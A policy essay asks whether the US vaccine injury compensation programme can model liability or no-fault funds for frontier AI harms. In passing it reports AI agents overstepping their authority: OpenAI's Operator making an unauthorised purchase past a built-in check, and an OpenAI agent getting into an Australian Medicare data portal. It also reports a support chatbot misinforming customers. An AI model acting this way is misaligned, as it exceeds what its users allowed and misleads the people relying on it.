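# How far vaccine injury compensation can serve as a model for frontier AI liability

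## How the vaccine programme works and who wants to copy it for AI

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) is a US federal programme that pays people for injuries from certain vaccines without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Congress created it in a 1986 law that also protects vaccine makers from most lawsuits over those injuries, and it opened for claims in 1988. Some writers now propose similar funds for harm from artificial intelligence, which raises the question of how far the vaccine model would suit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

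### The ordinary law of injury

Someone harmed in the United States normally has to sue whoever caused the harm. The usual ground is negligence, which means the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts tend to define the failure narrowly. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in the magazine Noema, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV, where the court will not ask whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Its second example is an AI developer that carries out the standard training, testing and evaluation before releasing a model. If a stranger gets round the model's safeguards and uses it to run an enormous internet scam, the developer will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

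Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts have traditionally kept this rule for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the ground that their work is an ultra-hazardous activity.

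A claimant who wins under either rule receives compensatory damages for losses such as medical bills, missed wages and pain. For especially bad conduct, a court may add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. The defendant pays both, and so has a reason to prevent the harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposals for AI, the main alternative to a fund, build on that incentive.

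Under no-fault compensation, a claimant still has to show an injury and its cause, but does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the money usually comes from a common fund. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, notes that American schemes of this kind usually limit access to the courts in exchange, as workers' compensation does. Strict liability also requires no proof of fault, but under it the party that caused the harm pays, whereas a fund spreads the cost over everyone who pays in, careful or not.

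### One claim, from petition to judgment

CBS News' television report *Vaccine court* describes Jacob Thompson, who had a seizure within hours of receiving a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis at his six-month check-up. By the age of two he could have 700 seizures in a day. The Thompsons could not have sued the manufacturer first, because the U.S. Code's section *Petitions for compensation* bars anyone from suing a vaccine's maker, or the person who gave the injection, for more than $1,000 before filing a claim with the VICP.

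The petitioner files a claim against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the US Court of Federal Claims. The chief special master assigns it to one of eight special masters, court officers who decide vaccine cases without a jury. The petitioner must have received one of the 16 vaccines on the official list. (COVID-19 vaccines fall under the separate and stricter Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program.) The injury must have lasted more than six months, required a hospital stay with surgery, or caused death. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), medical reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the programme, examine the records. Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary, and the manufacturer takes no part.

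Most of the argument is about causation, which the petitioner can establish in two ways. The easier way is to use the injury table, an official list that matches vaccines with injuries and with the period in which the first symptoms must appear. The table currently has 14 injuries, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by the health policy organisation KFF. For example, if chronic arthritis begins between seven and 42 days after a rubella vaccine, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat the presumption only by proving that something unrelated to the vaccine was the more likely cause.

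For claims that fall outside the table, the petitioner has to prove causation with evidence. In *Althen*, a federal appeals court required three things: a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in the particular patient, and suitable timing between the two. The standard for all three is "more likely than not", which is well short of scientific proof. The special master in Jacob's case found it more probable than not that the vaccinations had aggravated an underlying genetic mutation. The family's lawyer, Renée Gentry, conceded to CBS News that nobody could establish this with scientific certainty. According to Gentry, Congress wanted the programme to pay some people who had not been injured by a vaccine rather than miss some who had.

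Few successful petitions end in a ruling of that sort. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* reports that of the 11,050 petitions compensated from 2006 to 2024, the health department conceded 4,010, the court decided 534, and the two sides settled 6,506. In a settlement, neither the department nor the court finds that the vaccine caused the injury. The number of awards is therefore not a count of vaccine injuries, and much of the programme's work is paying claims where nobody has established the cause.

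The Thompsons received $2.1 million in July 2025, together with a lifetime annuity for Jacob's care. The U.S. Code limits two parts of a VICP award but not the total. The estate receives $250,000 for a death, and compensation for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000. Neither sum rises with inflation. Awards can run into the millions because the law does not cap compensation for medical care, rehabilitation or lost earnings, although the programme pays only for what insurance and most public health benefits do not cover. It pays no punitive damages. It pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails, provided the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, and the lawyer may not take a share of the award.

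After judgment, the petitioner has 90 days to accept the result or reject it and sue, under the U.S. Code's section *Authority to bring actions*; silence counts as acceptance. A petitioner may also withdraw and go to an ordinary court if the special master has not decided within 240 days. A lawsuit offers little, however, because under the U.S. Code a maker is not liable for side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared and carried proper warnings. The Supreme Court extended this bar to all claims of defective design in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Makers that complied with federal drug law are also exempt from punitive damages, unless they committed fraud, wrongly withheld safety information or broke the law in some other way related to vaccine safety.

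### The tax and the results

An excise tax on the vaccine's manufacturer or importer funds the awards. According to HRSA's *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, the rate is $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax is $0.75 on a standard flu vaccine and $2.25 on a measles-mumps-rubella vaccine.

Companies that sell the same vaccine pay the same tax per dose, even if one company's product injures more people. Congress once set different rates for different vaccines. Until August 1997, according to the U.S. Code, the tax was $4.56 on a dose of the old diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine and $0.06 on a dose without the pertussis component. But because those rates depended only on the type of vaccine, a company that improved its own production earned no discount.

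The fund is financially healthy. It held $4.66 billion at the end of September 2025, according to KFF, and in that financial year it earned more from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million). It pays a fairly steady stream of individual claims, each small compared with the balance.

By 1 August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 of the 30,096 petitions it had received, compensating 13,310 and dismissing 13,360. It had paid out about $5.6 billion, of which roughly $5.0 billion went to petitioners and $650 million to lawyers, according to HRSA's yearly accounts. About half of the decided petitions succeeded overall, but KFF found that the share rose from 28% in the financial years 2006 to 2015 to 77% in the following ten years. The earlier figure includes the mass dismissal of claims that vaccines had caused autism, for which the special masters found no credible evidence.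 The later figure is probably higher partly because the health department added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the injury table in 2017.

Awards are rare relative to the number of vaccine doses distributed. For 2006 to 2024, HRSA counts 11,050 compensated petitions and 5.65 billion doses distributed, or about two awards per million doses. HRSA's text gives the rate as approximately one per million, which is inconsistent with its counts. KFF calculated a rate of 1.89 per million from slightly older data.

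Congress designed the programme to be quicker than the courts, but speed is its weak point. HRSA reports an average of two to three years from filing to decision, and some cases take far longer. Ryan Farrell had a tetanus shot in 2017, fell ill within days and filed a claim in 2019. The special master ruled in his favour in July 2025, but the court had still not set the damages when CBS News reported his case. The law allows only eight special masters, while new petitions rose from 803 in the financial year 2015 to 1,301 in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service put the backlog at more than 3,400. The programme is struggling with a caseload that is small by the standards of any widely used consumer product.

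### Proposals for AI

Writers on several areas of AI policy have discussed no-fault compensation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers it for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf with little supervision. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits, and the net is a no-fault scheme. One of Haykel's examples is Operator, an OpenAI agent that in February 2025 spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a check against such purchases. The sum is trivial, but negligence law has trouble with cases like this, where a real loss occurs even though the developer had taken precautions. Haykel does not settle on a no-fault scheme and calls for more work on how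 to combine the three approaches. Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* deals only with injuries to patients from AI-assisted medical decisions.

The proposal closest to the VICP comes from Ha-Chi Tran, who argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) for a state-backed no-fault scheme, modelled on vaccine programmes, to cover harm from AI in regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises selected firms as they test a new product in real conditions, and relaxes some of the rules during the test. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first in 2015, for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act now provides for AI sandboxes. If a test causes harm, the firm generally pays. The EU rules make it fully liable for damage to third parties, and Utah's law explicitly exempts the state from liability.

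Tran thinks this arrangement fails the injured person, partly because the relaxed rules make negligence harder to prove. A negligence claim often rests on the defendant's breach of a regulation. If the regulator has suspended that regulation for the test, the firm hasn't breached it, and the claimant loses the most convenient proof of fault. AI adds to the difficulty because its workings are opaque and several parties may have contributed to the system. Even a claimant who can trace the harm to the product may be unable to identify who was responsible. Some harms would also be too widespread for a start-up to pay for. Strict liability would solve the problem of proof, but Tran worries that imposing it on private firms alone would discourage them from experimenting.

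The shorter companion paper, Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, argues that the state should pay because it designs and supervises the sandbox. This makes it a "co-producer of legal risk" with an obligation to people injured by the test. Tran adds that a fund would spare them from having to prove fault, ease the burden on small firms, especially in poorer countries, and strengthen public trust, and that it could run alongside strict liability. Tran leaves open whether the fund should replace lawsuits or supplement them, what the state could afford, and how government and industry would divide the cost.

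Tran's proposal is much narrower than a fund for all harm from frontier AI. In a sandbox, the regulator knows which firms are taking part and what they are testing, and it has agreed to the test. A company that decides on its own to release a frontier model does so without this state involvement, so Tran's main reason for public money largely doesn't apply. The concern for small firms doesn't justify a fund for the few large companies that build frontier models either. The argument about opacity applies only in part. A fund does not need to decide which of several companies was at fault, but if it follows the vaccine model, it does need some basis for saying that an AI system caused the injury. Tran's later paper, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), addresses the wider problem of AI harm that crosses borders and finds that scholars have given compensation far less thought than prevention.

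### Three functions of the vaccine programme

The VICP combines three functions, and a legislature could adopt one for AI without the others. The most visible is paying the injured. The injury table, the lower burden of proof and the free lawyer all help injured people get compensation, and none of them requires a ban on lawsuits. Tran's scheme would be this kind of fund if it ran alongside strict liability.

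The programme's limits on lawsuits serve a separate purpose, which is to protect the vaccine supply. Congress acted after lawsuits in the 1980s had driven some makers out of the market. Under the limits, injured people lost access to a jury and the chance of punitive damages, and they received the fund in return. Protection from lawsuits can also be offered without a fund, as Haykel's proposed incentive for AI companies would do.

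The programme also leaves safety to other institutions. A maker whose vaccine injures more people pays no extra tax, faces no punitive award in the vaccine court and does not attend the hearing. Congress could accept this because other bodies oversaw vaccine safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a vaccine before it goes on sale, and the law requires doctors and manufacturers to report the injuries listed in the programme's table to the health department. Two of the three exceptions to the ban on punitive damages support this oversight, since they apply to makers that hide information about a vaccine. The fund itself does little to prevent injuries, so under a similar fund for AI, the public's safety would depend mostly on whatever took the FDA's place.

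## Whether AI harms can be listed and traced like vaccine injuries

The vaccine programme's injury table spares claimants from proving causation. An AI fund could do the same only if officials could write an equivalent table. They would need a product that is the same for every user, a record of who received it and when, a short list of the injuries it causes, a time window in which each injury appears, and enough data to separate injuries the product caused from those that would have happened anyway.

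### How one table entry works

The *Vaccine Injury Table* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists several injuries for tetanus vaccines. They include a severe allergic reaction within four hours of the injection and brachial neuritis that begins two to 28 days after it. Brachial neuritis is an inflammation of the nerves that run from the neck to the arm, and it causes sudden shoulder pain followed by weakness.

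Suppose a woman has a tetanus booster on 1 March and the pain starts on 11 March. The clinic's records show which vaccine she had and when. Other patients had much the same product, so doctors can apply what they learned from those patients to her case. The regulations define each listed injury, and her medical notes will show whether she fits the definition. If she does, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause, because ten days is within the time window set for that injury. The presumption would not have applied if the pain had started in May.

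Brachial neuritis also affects people who have not had a vaccine, so officials need to know how often it would occur by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a condition affects 100 in a million unvaccinated people each year. About seven in a million vaccinated people would then develop it by coincidence in a 27-day window. If researchers find 20 cases per million vaccinated people in that window, roughly 13 are extra, and any one case is more likely than not to come from the vaccine. If they find nine, most of the cases are coincidence. The government's actual test for listing an injury is looser, requiring only evidence that the vaccine can cause it in some circumstances.

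That evidence is often missing even for vaccines. Before the last major revision of the table, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed 158 pairings of a vaccine with a possible injury. HHS (2017) reported that the Institute of Medicine had found the evidence inadequate for 135 of them.

The problem is worse for new products. When HHS added rotavirus vaccines in 1999, its notice, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, listed no injury for them because officials had not identified any. Two years later, HHS's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2001) proposed listing intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside the next part, for one type of rotavirus vaccine. HHS did not issue a broader rule on that injury until 2015. AI developers often replace a model in less than the two years HHS took to propose the first listing.

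### Four AI cases

The unauthorised egg purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator comes closest to meeting the conditions. According to Haykel, the reporter had given the agent access to his payment details by logging it into a grocery account. The purchase leaves a record, an unauthorised payment is easy to define, and the loss occurs at the moment of payment. The product is not fixed, since the same agent may behave differently on another website or after an update, but this matters less than it would for a vaccine. Nobody can watch a vaccine damage a nerve, so officials rely on statistics about other patients, whereas a log can record the agent placing the order. Disputes would probably be about permission, so a fund would need a rule for cases where a user asks an agent to find eggs and then objects to being charged for them.

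Harm from the breach of an Australian Medicare portal is harder to trace. An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of this until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. A breach could go on a list because it has a date and computer logs can link it to a particular agent. But the patients never used the agent and have to wait for someone to tell them about the breach. If a breach of this kind led to identity theft, the fraud might come years later, and a victim whose details had also leaked elsewhere could not tell which leak the thief had used. A short time window would exclude the late frauds, and a long one would include frauds that had nothing to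 do with AI.

A suicide after long chatbot use may be very well documented, but it does not meet most of the other conditions. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that the company Character.AI was responsible for a Florida teenager's suicide. A chatbot company may hold every message a user sent, which is far more than a clinic knows about a vaccination. But there is no standard dose, because each user helps to shape a different conversation. Use may go on for months, with no obvious date from which to measure the time to injury. Cause is also very hard to separate from coincidence. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users would not prove that the chatbot had raised it. A table entry for suicide within, for example, 30 days of heavy use would treat all such deaths alike, whereas a court can read the messages and consider whether the chatbot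 encouraged the person or steered them towards help.

If a terrorist used a model's help to make a weapon, the resulting injuries would lack almost all the features that allow vaccine injuries to be listed and traced. The victims would have had no contact with the model. Their injuries would depend on the weapon, the planning might take years, and there is no series of similar attacks from which to calculate a rate. Investigators might still trace the attack to the model if the developer had kept a record of the terrorist's questions, but the developer would have no such record if the terrorist ran a downloaded copy on a private computer. Even a complete log would not settle whether the attack would have succeeded without the model.

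The evidence for AI harm is therefore often the opposite of the evidence for vaccine injury. There may be detailed evidence about one case but hardly any useful statistics about the rest. A table helps when there are useful statistics but little evidence about the individual case, so it is least useful for the AI harms that are easiest to trace.

### Starting with a narrow fund

Self-driving car crashes fall somewhere between vaccine injuries and the harms of frontier AI. The legal scholar Tracy Pearl proposed a compensation fund for crash victims some years before AI agents such as Operator came on the market. A crash happens at a known time and place, and motor insurers have priced such injuries for decades. The software may change with each update, as an AI model does, but it only drives. Usually nobody doubts that the crash caused the injury, but the parties dispute whether the driver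 or the software caused the crash. Makers of self-driving systems mostly won that dispute until August 2025, when, as Haykel notes, a US jury found Tesla liable for the first time over a crash involving its Autopilot. A fund that covered every self-driving car crash could compensate victims without settling who or what caused it.

Haykel looks for a similar basis for AI agents and finds much less. On Haykel's account, a fund would need a payment schedule covering different kinds of loss, such as unauthorised transactions or business disruption. Administrators would then only have to verify that a harm had occurred and that it fell into one of the categories. That check is not enough, because a schedule can set the payment for a loss without establishing its cause. In one of Haykel's own examples, from April 2025, a bug kept logging out customers of Cursor, a coding tool, when they used a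 second device. The company's support chatbot wrongly told them that this was official policy, and many cancelled their subscriptions. Some may have left because of the chatbot's answer and others because of the bug, and a fund for AI harm would have to tell them apart.

A compensation program for AI harms would also have to decide what to charge developers. Haykel points out that there is too little data on how often losses happen and how large they are. Without it, administrators might charge too little to pay the claims or so much that they hold back development. Car accidents, vaccine injuries and oil spills happen within fairly well-understood limits, but AI agents do many different jobs in many settings. Haykel suggests a federal system for reporting incidents as a first step.

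If membership of an AI compensation fund were voluntary, the safest firms might leave. Suppose two developers each pay $5 million a year into the fund, and one causes $1 million of harm a year and the other $9 million. The safer firm would save $4 million by leaving and paying its own claims, and the other firm's contribution would have to rise to $9 million. The vaccine programme avoids this because its tax is compulsory. A compulsory AI fund would keep the safer firm in but make it subsidise its competitor. Haykel adds that shared payment could weaken every firm's reason to take care.

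Haykel suggests starting with pilots in narrow fields such as financial services and customer service. A pilot might cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. This looks like the right place to start, since causation is clear and each claim would supply some of the missing data. Haykel also mentions the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for AI could pay victims before anyone had established which company was responsible.

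A fund could also work without a list. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed "AI guarantee schemes", at least partly funded by the industry and modelled on those that back up the financial system. The schemes would pay people who are unlikely to get compensation through the courts because the harm was unforeseeable or suing would cost too much. They could cover new kinds of harm that no table would include. However, removing the need to show that a harm was foreseeable does not help a person who cannot show that an AI system caused it.

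### Claims that arrive before the table

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) shows what can happen to claims over a new product when there is no injury table. It has tables for pandemic flu and smallpox products but not for COVID-19 ones, so people who blame a COVID-19 vaccine have to prove causation case by case. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims received by 1 June 2026, of which 14,152 concerned COVID-19. The programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible for compensation. That is just under 2%, compared with about half of decided petitions in the VICP.

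The missing table explains only part of this gap. HRSA denied 3,081 claims because the medical records never arrived and 2,673 because the claims were filed late, together almost three-quarters of all denials. Claimants generally have one year to file after receiving the product, and KFF notes that the CICP does not pay for a lawyer. HRSA denied another 419 claims because they did not specify a product that the programme covers. Of the claims decided on the evidence, 149 succeeded and 1,682 failed, a success rate of about 8%.

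The standard of proof is also much stricter than the VICP's "more likely than not". Claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", and the timing of an injury alone is not enough. The law professor Reiss points out in *Liability for COVID-19 Vaccine Harms* that evidence of this quality may not exist when a vaccine is new.

According to HRSA's figures, 109 of the 1,566 COVID-19 claims it decided on the evidence succeeded, or 7%. For all other products, some of which have an injury table, 40 of 265 succeeded, or 15%. The difference is in the direction one would expect if tables help claimants, but the comparison is rough because the products vary and the second group is small.

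The CICP is a warning for AI because injured people lost the right to sue years before officials had a list of injuries to put in its place. The claimants' lawyer Maglio (2026) explains in *Restoring Remedies for Serious Vaccine Injuries* that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines are immune from almost all lawsuits until the end of 2029, with an exception for wilful misconduct. If a legislature gave AI developers similar protection in return for a fund, and then found that nobody could write a list of AI harms, people harmed by AI could end up in the same position.

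### Who controls the list

A table also gives power to whoever writes it. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* explains that the health secretary can add injuries to the VICP table, delete them and change the time windows. The process is slow, with at least 90 days for an expert commission and 180 days for public comment, but a new administration can still reverse its predecessor's decisions. In January 2021 officials published a rule to remove the shoulder injuries added in 2017. In March, under a new president and before the rule took effect, HHS (2021) proposed to cancel it. Shoulder injuries are still on the table. KFF notes that the law requires neither the commission nor the comment period for the CICP.

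In July 2026 the department announced plans for a CICP table for COVID-19 products. According to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, the proposal was due in November and the comment period was to end in January 2027. The proposal appears to be late. *HHS's Broken Promises* (2026), from the unreliable anti-vaccine website Natural News, reports that the department missed its target of 30 November. A likely candidate for the table is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the vaccines cause in rare cases, mostly in young men. AMGA (2026) traces the idea of a table to a 2023 federal agenda under President Biden, before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. But Kennedy has called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made. In Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*,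 the lawyer Richard Hughes sees the benefit of a list but fears that Kennedy could make a scientifically unsound one and argue that no court may review it.

Kennedy has also started to change how the government collects the underlying data. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* describes a wider effort to study health problems after vaccination, which the department launched in October 2026. It includes a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries, and an update of the national reporting system. More reports could help researchers notice a real side effect. But a report shows only that an illness followed a vaccination, and paying for reports will probably increase their number even if the vaccines do no harm. If officials treated the count as proof of causation, they would list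 coincidental illnesses as vaccine injuries. A table of AI harms would face similar pressure, as well as pressure from a few large developers with good reason to keep entries off it.

### Tracing harm in court

A claimant in court also has to prove what caused the harm, so the difficulty of writing an injury table does not by itself favour the courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that claimants will often be able to prove this for AI, and contrasts AI with climate change. Economists can estimate how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to the total damage, but tracing any one loss to a particular emission is extremely difficult, so a tax suits carbon better than lawsuits do. Weil expects that the risk a developer's decision adds will be hard to measure in advance, but that once AI causes harm, the claimant can often trace it to a particular system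 and to the people who built or deployed it.

Some early cases fit this view. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a bereavement fare, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024, and Haykel's account of the case suggests no difficulty in tracing the loss to the chatbot's answer. Still, Weil is making a forecast, and concedes that the tracing will not be perfect. If Meta released a model openly and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if Chinese companies learned from the release, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system caused an accident, no court would make Meta pay for it. Weil also thinks lawsuits cannot address political disinformation and election interference, and nobody could write a table entry for these harms either.

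Courts can also deny compensation to people whose loss is easy to trace. In the Operator case, OpenAI could argue that the reporter was partly to blame for logging the agent into the account. According to Haykel, four states and the District of Columbia bar claimants who are even 1% at fault, and another 33 states bar those whose share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. A no-fault fund for unauthorised transactions could pay such claimants in all of these places.

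Legislatures could borrow the idea of a presumption without creating a fund. Haykel suggests that if an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice led to an injury, courts should presume the developer liable unless the developer proves it took reasonable safeguards. The claimant could prove fault more easily, but would still have to show that the departure caused the injury.

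## Whether AI developers need the protection that vaccine makers received

Congress limited vaccine makers' liability in 1986 because it feared a vaccine shortage. A similar limit for AI developers would need a separate justification.

### The vaccine shortage of the 1980s

In the early 1980s many parents came to believe that the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine had caused their children's seizures and brain damage. The vaccine's makers faced only nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade, according to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In December 1984 federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses so that infants would have enough vaccine. The price rose from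 well under a dollar a dose at the start of the decade to $11.40 in 1986, about $8 of which went towards liability costs.

Supporters of the shield argued that lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market, that the public would suffer if vaccines ran short, and that makers could not predict their liability well enough to build it into the price. They also argued that federal licensing and monitoring would keep vaccines safe without the threat of lawsuits, and that the new fund would still pay the injured.

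The vaccine market recovered after makers were shielded from liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits the shield with more vaccine research, several new vaccines and partly stabilised prices. The End the Vaccine Carveout Act, a Senate bill from February 2026, would remove the shield. The main objection is that makers would leave the market again and supply would suffer. This has some force because makers did leave in the 1980s, but American doctors have since replaced the pertussis vaccine behind most of the lawsuits with one that has fewer side effects.

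### Lawsuits and the supply of AI

AI developers are not leaving the market. Ramakrishnan's article lists about a dozen lawsuits over harm from chatbots, mostly suicides, and notes that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of them in January 2026. It also cites an April Bloomberg report that the largest American technology companies were raising their AI spending for the year above $700 billion. Lederle faced potential claims far larger than its revenue from its vaccine, and the AI cases so far have not exposed any developer to claims nearly that large relative to revenue.

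More lawsuits may still come, however. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks claimants will sue the richest company involved, whoever is most to blame. If a Chinese start-up built an agent on a model from the American developer Anthropic and the agent hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easier target. Ball also warns that a single bad ruling could delay American AI development by more than a month while the United States is competing with China. But a delay of a few months is much less serious than running out of a childhood vaccine.

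Research on other industries suggests that the effect of liability on innovation depends heavily on how much liability companies face. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared liability insurance costs with research spending across American manufacturing. Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, and very high costs with less. At the average level in their sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%. One explanation is that companies facing claims over a dangerous design have a reason to look for a safer one.

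Galasso and Luo (2018), in *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, studied a case where liability discouraged innovation. Around 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after the lawsuits, implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents for the raw materials did not drop significantly.

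Implants were a tiny market for DuPont and easy to abandon. Frontier AI developers are unlikely to abandon AI, which is their main business or central to their plans, but they might well abandon particular uses of it. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose model could stop it from answering medical questions and lose little revenue. Heavy liability is therefore more likely to narrow what the models do than to take them off the market.

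### Who benefits from AI

Most childhood vaccines also protect people who do not receive them, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others. If makers stop selling such a vaccine, the harm therefore extends well beyond their customers. In the 2026 paper on cross-border harm, Tran doubts that AI products are a public good in the same way, since private companies develop most AI for profit. Tran accepts no-fault compensation in principle but objects to state backing, because the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits. Tran would make an exception where the government is closely involved in creating the risk, as in a regulatory sandbox.

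One counterargument is that AI also benefits people who do not pay for it. Ramakrishnan argues that such benefits are especially likely from a technology with as many uses as computers or the internet. When a chatbot helps a doctor find the right diagnosis, the answer may be worth far more to the patient than the developer earns from it. Releasing a model openly lets outside researchers study its safety, although it also makes the model easier to misuse.

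AI's wide benefits are a good reason to avoid rules that would suppress valuable uses, but they do not justify immunity from all injury claims. Computers also had wide benefits, and their makers did not need such immunity. Vaccine makers had a stronger case because children depended on one or two suppliers for a product with no substitute. If one AI developer closed its medical service, several others could still offer one.

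### Whether developers can price the risk

A company can cover predictable liability by raising its prices. Vaccine makers raised theirs in the 1980s, but they could not predict how large the verdicts would be, and insurers were cutting back. Ball describes an insurance panic in which vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns struggled to get coverage.

General-purpose AI models raise a similar problem in one respect, because their risks are hard to insure. Ramakrishnan points out that the maker of a narrow system, such as one that drives a car, can foresee most of the ways it might cause harm, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot. Although rare disasters are unpredictable, insurers have begun to sell cover for some ordinary AI losses. According to Tran, large insurers are testing policies for false statements by chatbots, where the victim is usually easy to identify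 and the loss easy to measure.

Developers also have more control over the risk than vaccine makers did. A vaccine maker cannot change a licensed product whenever it learns of a side effect, and some side effects are unavoidable. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests, correct the model's behaviour and suspend users. It gives up most of this control if it chooses to publish the model for anyone to download.

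### Who would keep developers careful

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on extra testing and prevent $30 million of expected harm to outsiders. If the developer is liable for that harm, the testing saves it $20 million. If a fund pays, and the developer's contribution does not depend on how much harm it causes, skipping the testing saves it $10 million. A private insurer could charge careless developers more, but a flat levy like the vaccine tax would charge careful and careless developers the same rate. A liability shield without a compensation fund gives the developer the same incentive to skip testing and leaves the injured person with the loss.

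Congress relied on regulators to keep vaccine makers careful, and the justices in *Bruesewitz* disagreed about how well this worked. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures in 1992, at six months old, after a dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. After the vaccine court rejected their claim, her parents sued the maker, arguing that it had kept selling an outdated design when a safer one was possible. By six votes to two, the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars such lawsuits. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that Congress had left decisions about vaccine design to the FDA and a federal vaccine programme, which have expertise that juries lack. Congress had also provided for research into safer vaccines.

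Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justice Ginsburg joined, argued that this left a "regulatory vacuum". The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but it does not make a company replace an approved vaccine with a better design. Competition may not do so either, because many vaccines have only one or two suppliers. The dissenters saw lawsuits over design as the main pressure on makers to keep improving their products.

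Even the majority's argument depends on a regulator that can keep a dangerous product off the market, and the United States has none for frontier AI. California and New York require developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents. Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that large developers must have plans for reducing risk and undergo an independent audit every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce the law. But none of the three states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. A vaccine-style shield would therefore remove one of the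 few existing pressures on developers before anything comparable to the FDA had replaced it.

Liability can discourage a company from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of careful testing may help a developer defend itself, but also gives claimants evidence that the developer knew of the risk. This matters more for AI than for most products because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that detailed regulation of AI might be premature. The 2026 article calls it urgent because models are now acquiring highly dangerous abilities, and argues that government bodies or independent experts should have the power to check how developers handle the risks.

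### Protection in exchange for certification

Ball's proposal is the best version of the case for protection because it tries to replace the pressure from lawsuits with private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would be immune from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer.

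The immunity would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose own experimental model escaped and caused harm. Ball also suggests lawmakers could withhold full immunity for the largest disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million in property damage.

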